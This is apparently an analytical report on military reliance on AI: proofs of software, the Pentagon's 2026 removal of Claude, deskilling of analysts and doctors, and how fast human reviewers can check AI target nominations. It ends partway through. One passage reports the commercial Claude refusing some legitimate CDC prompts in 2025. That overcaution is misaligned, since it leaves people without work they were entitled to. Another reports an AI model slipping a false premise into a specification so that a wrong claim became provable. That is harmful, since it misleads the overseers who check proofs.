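Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. In the best-known case, experts spent 20 person-years proving that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem applied Claude to 123 widely used open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports that Claude found bugs during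 this work that had gone unnoticed for years.

The team started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems and proved, for 239 test programs, that no input smaller than 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not have established this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

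The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is, because proving that a program does not crash is much weaker than proving that it does exactly what it should. The 239 programs also cover only about two entry points per library. And the proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V processor under Linux, while a battle management system runs many programs at once across many machines. Even so, work that once took a research career now takes weeks, and a guarantee against crashes would be valuable for plenty of military code.

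### What a proof leaves out

Errors can survive in the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. *Who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents built and proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that a tester then ran it 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application's own code. The tester did find two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. On balance this is good evidence for proof, since the proved part held up, but an attacker can still target the unproved parts.

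Many serious software errors never cause a crash. For example, a program could assign the same interceptor to two incoming missiles and keep running normally. Programmers call this a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks a rule its designers took for granted. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof could rule out the double assignment, but only if someone had thought to include a rule against it in the specification.

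The specification can itself be wrong, and an AI that writes it may introduce an error without any warning. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers deliberately supplied a false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One model translated the step but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

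Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise it takes, but the measurements they cite come from others. In one study, an AI agent produced formal statements that passed the computer's checks 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5%. In another, frontier models wrote specifications of real software that scored nearly 100% for grammar but about 46% for agreement with the code.

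Some military tasks cannot be specified exactly. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares software to a car, in which the engine has a precise job but no formula defines a comfortable seat. Code that reads a radio message or moves a fin is like the engine. Target recognition is more like the seat, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels are a missile launcher. A proof could show that Maven never crashes while displaying a target list, but it could not have shown that the building in Minab was a school, because the error was in the records.

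Proof therefore works best for the lower layers of a weapon's software, and people still have to decide what those layers should do. Keles adds that people need to review the definitions and the model of the machine, and that even seL4 had bugs after years of such review. AI now produces proved software far faster than experts can examine what has been proved.

A proof does not remove the dependence on AI either. When engineers change a program, they generally have to repair its proof too. Keles puts Claude's output for the Theorem project at a billion lines of Rocq, which no human team could revise by hand during a war. The proof does make it easier to change supplier, because the checker accepts a valid proof from any source. A military that owns its specifications could give the job to a rival company's model and check the result against the same specifications.

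## What happened when the Pentagon tried to remove an AI model?

In February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude and gave the military six months to phase it out. The next day American forces began striking Iran, with Claude running inside the Maven Smart System. The removal that followed is the closest thing yet to a test of whether a military can give up an AI model it uses in war.

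### From first clearance to removal order

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024. It was the only large language model publicly known to operate there until early 2026, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The details of the clearance and the agreement, and most of the dates below, come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The appeal dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

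| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude |
| 24 February 2026 | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the company is a supply-chain risk |
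| 3–5 March | Hegseth formally designates the company, and the Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove its products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | The California court blocks Trump's order and one of two designations |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 1 May | The Pentagon clears more AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks |
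| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Published dates for the designation differ because it came in stages. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported it on 27 February, when Hegseth had only announced it on social media. The formal documents are dated 3 March, the date the appeals judges used in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the company received the letter on 4 March and the full determination on 19 March. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) treated the Pentagon's public statement on 5 March as the moment of designation.

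### What each side wanted

The dispute grew out of talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI tools. The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

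Amodei's reasons were partly technical. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he objected that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) notes that the Pentagon can already collect large amounts of personal information, from social media posts to gun permits. AI could extract far more from those records. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

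Hegseth saw the restrictions as an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander in the middle of an attack would then have to wait for the company's answer. Judge Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond these usage limits.

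The law that Hegseth first cited defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael defended the label in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. The government backed away from that claim in court. Anthropic's undisputed evidence showed that a deployed Claude model does not change and that the company cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using.

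The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to build the next model honestly. Its own conduct is hard to reconcile with that fear, because on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviews each designation. In California, Lin ruled in August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Much of the evidence came from what officials had said. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that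 one part of Hegseth's order, which forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, had no legal basis.

In a case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judges Katsas and Rao formed the majority, and Judge Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were reason enough to treat it as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

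The courts therefore disagree about how much distrust of a supplier can justify. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a response from a think tank that backs the government's position, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to call Claude more dangerous than its replacements, since the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model.

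Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the government. The request was still pending in November.

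Lin expressly left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, so it could remove Claude whichever side won the lawsuits. The lawsuits affected the removal mainly by giving staff who liked Claude a reason to wait.

### Signs that the Pentagon depended on Claude

After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used its model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports the account he gave on a podcast in March. Michael wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next such raid, and he raised the concern with Hegseth. He said it was "a whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders to find themselves "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

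Michael was defending the designation at the time and bringing in Anthropic's competitors, so he had a reason to make the reliance sound alarming. But the fear of a refusal had some basis. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

The government's threats are better evidence of dependence than the podcast, because officials have little reason to threaten a supplier they can easily do without. On 24 February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law under which the government could have compelled Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Three days later Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

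Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. Trump reserved the six-month period for agencies like the Pentagon. According to news reports that Lin cited, the Pentagon's National Security Agency had even begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, by about April.

Claude also remained in use during the Iran campaign (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). One expert told Reuters that this was the clearest signal of how highly the Pentagon valued the model. But the order allowed six more months of use, and few commanders would change their software in the first week of a war.

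The best-known estimate of how long it would take to replace a system comes from Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, who said in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that certifying the replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Saunders had helped the military adopt chatbots, and his industry earns money from such projects, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months.

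An official quoted in the same report said staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel. The official was complying but thought the change was wasteful. An IT contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Other staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement before the deadline.

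Most of these people spoke anonymously, and several had put a lot of work into Claude. They knew the daily work better than Hegseth did, but people who have just learned a tool tend to dislike losing it, even if the replacement is as good. Delaying in the hope of a settlement also depends on a guess about politics, so it is weak evidence of whether the agency could have managed without the model.

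### The case that Claude was easy to replace

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude was closer to a chatbot than to an agent that acts by itself. In Kahn's account, it sat "on top" of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons. Removing it would therefore leave the sensors, databases and weapons underneath working.

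A source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping models was simple. Palantir sells Maven, so people close to the company have a reason to reassure customers that the platform would still work if it lost one model. The claim may well be true of installation, which takes minutes, but Reuters' source said Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven.

Kahn also expected the change to be difficult. She said Pentagon software approvals can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. She expected the risk of automation bias to be slightly higher at first, because users who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would keep checking for those while the new model made different ones.

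### How the replacement went

Within hours of the announcement against Anthropic, OpenAI said it had agreed to put its models on the classified networks. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals were calling small AI companies in April. On 1 May the Pentagon cleared more suppliers for its most highly classified networks, so it no longer had to rely on a single company. Kane and Chaudhry write that the number of suppliers rose from one to eight, but the Breaking Defense report they cite lists seven.

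The Marine Corps had moved sooner. On 20 March, about two weeks after the formal designation, the director of one of its technology projects said the service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. At least one service evidently thought it could manage without Claude.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. In early October a BBC report, republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

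The original 180 days ended on 1 September, so the last tenth of the work ran late. The whole change still took only about seven months, well under Saunders's estimate. Michael had as much interest in calling it a success in September as in sounding the alarm in March, and he offered no measurements. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite for its struggle to remove Claude date from March, when the work had barely begun.

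Part of the speed may have come from less checking. In January the Pentagon had set up a board that can waive some of the department's testing and contracting rules, and it had ordered staff to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry find that the department did not add evaluation staff or facilities to match the longer list of suppliers. The estimate of 12 to 18 months may have been fair for the old procedure. If so, the Pentagon replaced Claude faster partly by taking on the risk that the new models have faults nobody has found yet.

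One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, a portal that did not let users build agents or connect AI to their email. The plan to put Claude on the portal had collapsed in the dispute. The gap therefore reflects how the Pentagon sets up its tools more than the effect of removing Claude from classified networks.

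### Did the Pentagon depend on Claude?

Replacing Claude (R) almost certainly took longer than an enemy would have allowed (T). OpenAI signed within hours, but clearing the wider list of suppliers took two months, moving Maven took perhaps four, and the rest took about seven. If Claude had suddenly failed during the 38 days of strikes on Iran, or in a month-long fight over Taiwan, the Pentagon could not have installed, approved and adapted a replacement before the most important fighting was over.

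The share of capability lost (L) is harder to estimate. It was probably close to zero for the strikes themselves, judging by the number of targets Maven could process without Claude. It was larger for intelligence summaries, data searches and software development, but nobody has published a measurement. Claude therefore did not meet the test for hitting targets, though it may have met it for some of the staff work around the strikes.

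The episode mainly shows supplier dependence, which the Pentagon has since reduced by finding more suppliers, as armies have long done with fuel. Michael acknowledged in September that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. If one of the newly cleared models fails today, staff can switch to another that already runs on the same networks. There is less sign of skill dependence. The officials who went back to Excel disliked it, but they still knew how to do the work. They had used Claude for two years at most, probably too short a time to forget the older method.

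The removal was also less disruptive than a cyberattack or sudden technical failure would be, because those would come without warning. Anthropic had offered to help with the change, and Claude could keep running while staff prepared its replacements. Since those replacements were also language models, the removal didn't test how well staff would cope without any.

No one tried to remove Maven itself, and it went on displacing older tools while the Pentagon was changing the models inside it. Palantir owns Maven, although taxpayers paid for its development, as Toh and Mullins point out. If Maven stopped working, having seven or eight suppliers of language models would be of little help to an officer who can only reach those models through Maven.

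## Do soldiers and staffs lose the ability to work without AI?

The officials who went back to Excel when the Pentagon withdrew Claude had not used Claude long enough to forget the older method, but a staff that has relied on AI for ten years may have forgotten it. This loss of ability through disuse is called deskilling. Researchers have found signs of it in doctors, and have found that programmers learn less when AI does the work for them. No one seems to have measured either effect in a military staff.

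### How the fallback disappears

Suppose ten analysts search satellite images for missile launchers, and their headquarters gives them software that draws a box around each likely launcher.

1. Practice falls, because the analysts now check boxes instead of searching whole images.
2. Their ability to search an unmarked image decays, and nobody notices while the software works.
3. Experienced analysts leave, and their replacements have only ever worked with boxes.
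4. Headquarters sees that five people can do the job and moves the other five posts elsewhere.

These losses multiply. If headquarters keeps half the posts, and each remaining analyst searches unmarked images at 80% of the old standard, the section can do 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the work it once did by hand. In this example, cutting posts reduces the section's capacity more than the loss of skill does. It is also harder to reverse, because headquarters has to recruit, vet and train new analysts, while those who are out of practice may need only a few weeks to recover their skills.

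A 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base shows why such cuts are tempting. An AI system produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were rated workable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were rated workable. Richards and Arrington (2026) note in *The Machine Staff* that the vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", which experienced planners still had to finish.

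Richards and Arrington nevertheless favour smaller headquarters, which can disperse more easily and emit fewer signals for an enemy to detect. They would mainly cut the staff who produce information and keep those who coordinate it and are accountable for it. They also warn that spare staff help a headquarters keep working if it loses a network link or a section chief. But the cuts would fall mainly on the people who would have to do the software's work if it failed.

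### Doctors who had become used to AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video, much as Maven does on an analyst's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

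A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI, some before AI software was introduced and the rest afterwards, when the doctors were using it on other patients. The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study had no control group, however, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, and finds that research has not established how large such effects are or how long they last.

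A Norwegian trial found no loss in doctors' ability to work without AI after they had used it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

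| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the contrast with Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once people return to working without AI.

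For a military, the timing of the Polish study is closer to the first days after an AI failure. Jamming or a cyberattack would interrupt a staff's normal use of AI, and the first plans it made without AI might be the most important. The Norwegian trial is a better guide to how the staff would perform some months later.

The Norwegian result is not conclusive either. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

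### Newcomers who never learn

AI may harm military staffs more by hindering learning than by causing officers to forget skills, because officers change posts every few years and someone is always new. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, sponsored by Anthropic, on how AI affects learning. According to DevClass (2026), 52 mainly junior software engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant. All then took a 14-question quiz on what they had learned.

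Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unassisted group's score, though news reports called it a 17% drop. The AI group was particularly weak at debugging, the skill a programmer needs when an AI's code goes wrong, and didn't finish significantly faster. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

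The engineers' quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026). But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. The quiz also came soon after the tasks, so it did not measure whether the gap lasted.

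*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* found a similar pattern. In the 2026 experiment, people worked on logic puzzles without AI, then with optional AI help, then without AI again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse once it was gone. Here too, the worse performance could partly reflect weaker solvers asking for more help.

Some newcomers do benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. The sample is tiny, but the result is plausible because a box around a polyp shows a trainee what to look for. A finished program may teach its user very little. A new image analyst might therefore learn from Maven's boxes, while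 a new planner who receives a complete plan might not.

### Cognitive surrender

People lose practice fastest when they stop trying to work out answers themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender: adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of constructing one. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone deliberately gives a tool a limited task, such as using a calculator to do a sum.

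The three experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. The questions came from an adapted version of a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In a classic example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others.

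The participants consulted the chatbot more than half the time. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even after errors. In the later experiments, neither time pressure nor payment for correct answers removed the pattern.

Given those averages, access to the chatbot raises a person's overall score as long as the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time. Surrendering to the chatbot therefore usually makes sense on a quiz, but it makes much less sense in war, where one wrong target can matter more than many right ones.

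Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported that the users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The rise in their confidence suggests that many of them did not know it was wrong. The experiments tested people while the chatbot was available, so they did not measure deskilling. They do support one step in the argument that relying on AI causes deskilling, because a person who adopts the AI's answer has not practised finding one.

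### What is known about soldiers

The closest military evidence comes from a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team of staff officers used Donovan, an AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, yet one still defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

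Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It covers one team and a model that is now old, and nobody tested whether the officers planned worse afterwards. The episode resembles cognitive surrender more than lost skill, and the officers found the flaw themselves.

Some findings from hospitals and software firms probably apply to military staffs. An analyst who checks boxes drawn on satellite images does much the same visual work as a doctor watching for polyps. But doctors examine real patients every week and often get a laboratory result soon afterwards. A staff in peacetime may wait years to learn whether its plans would have worked, so its skills could decay without anyone noticing. However, armed forces spend much of peacetime training, which gives them more opportunity than a busy hospital to practise without AI.

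Senior officers and researchers are worried about this, even without direct evidence. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on adapting its forces to new technology, told Defense One that people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way". He wants them to still be able to criticise what AI shows them, so that they don't believe a false picture. The computer scientist Morteza Dehghani said the step-by-step style of language models could discourage experienced analysts from following a hunch, which is sometimes how they spot a rare exception.

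Emelia Probasco wrote about this problem in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2026. *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), a notice from CSET, her research centre at Georgetown University, describes the essay as examining how growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgment. The essay focuses on the Pentagon's push to bring more capable systems into both operations and training. Using AI in training adds a separate risk, because training is where a force would otherwise maintain skills it no longer uses in operations.

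Probasco earlier found that 20 people with Maven could match a staff of 2,000. A force hollowed out to those 20 would have 1% of its old staff when Maven failed, even if none of them had forgotten anything.

Guthrie, writing on an Australian Army website, fears that officers will become "validators rather than thinkers", because he thinks people build judgement by struggling to solve problems. Slow manual planning also forced staffs to dwell on difficult questions, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website. That is a fair point about training, but in battle a slow plan can arrive too late to be useful.

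### How the Navy gave up the stars and took them back

The US Naval Academy, which educates future officers, once dropped and later restored instruction in celestial navigation, the manual method of finding a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars. The navigator measures a star's height above the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time and looks up the star's position in an almanac. This places the ship somewhere on a large circle on the earth's surface. Sightings of two or three more stars give further circles, and the ship is where they cross.

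A skilled navigator can get within a mile or two using celestial navigation. GPS is accurate to a few metres, works under cloud and requires no arithmetic. The Naval Academy dropped its celestial navigation requirement in the late 1990s, and the wider Navy stopped teaching it in the following decade. This was reasonable as long as GPS worked, and it freed hours for other subjects.

The Navy resumed celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011 because it feared jamming and cyberattacks, and the Naval Academy followed in 2015. An officer in the academy's navigation department said the computers were excellent but had no backup. The new lessons covered only the basics in a few hours, which is not enough to make someone good at using a sextant on a rolling deck.

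The Navy had several advantages in relearning celestial navigation. Textbooks and almanacs contained the whole method, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. Officers who had learned it in the 1990s were still serving, though nearly all of them would have retired if the Navy had waited another 20 years. The Navy could also take its time because it wasn't fighting a major naval war.

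Military planning has textbooks too, so a staff could relearn the formal steps fairly quickly. Judging whether a plan will work is harder to recover, because officers develop that ability by making plans and seeing some of them fail. Planners also have nothing like the almanac, which gives a navigator a correct answer to check against.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Losing some skills does no harm. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 fighters taking off from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn sees AI as continuing a long shift of work from people to machines, from mechanical bombsights to bombs that need only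 a set of coordinates.

The example is convincing for a short, standard task that engineers can test thousands of times, but campaign planning is not that kind of task. Even on the carrier, the flight manual instructs pilots to monitor the launch closely, so they still need to know what a good launch looks like.

A force has reason to preserve a skill if it would need the skill after the AI system failed, or if people need the skill to judge the system's output. Both reasons apply to estimating how much fuel a brigade will need, but neither applies to formatting briefing slides by hand.

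Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, proposes that commanders draw a "competence line" by deciding which tasks to give to machines, which to share with them, and which their soldiers must be able to do alone. Commanders would then train and test people accordingly. The proposal is sensible, but commanders will find it hard to carry out because practising a task unaided takes time away from learning to do it faster with AI.

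New skills can partly replace the old ones. A RAND report recommends that the US Air Force treat AI skills as part of its readiness for war and build them through a series of short certificates, according to *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026). Knowing how to question a model and recognise its typical mistakes is valuable while the model works, but not when the network goes down.

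The order of learning may also matter. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that military students should master basic skills before they work with AI, because its author says that only decades of earlier experience make it possible for them to use AI well. The programmers' results fit this advice, but the experiment did not test it directly.

### Training and testing without AI

Tests without AI give people a reason to keep their own skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 study, tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looked in their practice records for signs that AI was replacing practice. Ordinary users with stronger signs improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to two elite contests that ban AI. The researchers attribute the difference to the contests selecting people who use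 AI alongside practice, not instead of it. Armies could similarly require officers to pass a planning test without AI before promotion.

Some forces already train for the failure of technology they rely on. The US Army has returned to paper maps and the Navy uses sextants to prepare people for the loss of GPS. At the War College, instructors discouraged the wargame team from using AI at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they consult AI, and that training show them how the models fail.

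The Pentagon is putting far more visible effort into getting people to use AI than into keeping their skills sharp. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders, and in August it added a military version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. Defense One found little evidence that the department was trying to preserve its users' skills or monitoring the effects of AI on them. A former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy the models might explain this.

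Usage records don't show whether people have kept their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the large datasets on how people use AI contain millions of observations but no measure of learning. The Pentagon can likewise count Maven's users and tokens, but those counts don't show whether any of the users could still plan a strike without AI.

A force could test whether its staff are losing the ability to work without AI by adapting the Norwegian trial. It could switch off the AI without warning for a day, give the staff a realistic planning problem and have experienced officers score the result. Units that adopted Maven years ago have no score from before they used it, but repeating the exercise every year would still show whether their unaided work was getting worse.

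## Can people oversee systems that work faster than they do?

Even analysts who have kept all their skills need time to use them. Suppose an AI system nominates 5,000 targets a day, the highest rate reported for Maven, and 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift. Together they have 14,400 minutes, or about 2.9 minutes per target if nobody takes a break. Spending ten minutes on each target would require about 70 reviewers.

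The result depends heavily on the pace. At the average rate of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, the same 20 people would have 42 minutes for each. At the first day's rate of about 1,000, they would have a little over 14 minutes. The shortage of time therefore comes partly from decisions about how many targets to process and how many reviewers to employ.

### What a reviewer can check in three minutes

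In three minutes a reviewer can look at the image, read the label and compare the coordinates with the no-strike list. The reviewer may notice that a supposed missile launcher is a fuel truck, but will not have time to find older satellite photographs, search public sources or call the analyst who wrote the original record. The image may look convincing even if that record is wrong.

The system has already done much of the deciding when officers review its output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software can "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, analysts receive a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. One target prepares to move, so an analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius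 and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The officers can then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. But the system supplies both the estimate and the options, so they cannot reject assumptions it doesn't show them or choose options it left out.

The choice of model can affect which options a human reviewer sees. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models act for nations in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Both models are now old, and Drinkall used them without military adaptation, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the gap suggests that two models could give a planner quite different options for the same crisis, and a planner who saw only one model's options would not know how the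 other's differed.

### The aircraft identification experiments

Automation bias can mean following a machine's wrong advice or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, is called algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow advice in a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

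1. Each participant completed five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether the answer was right.
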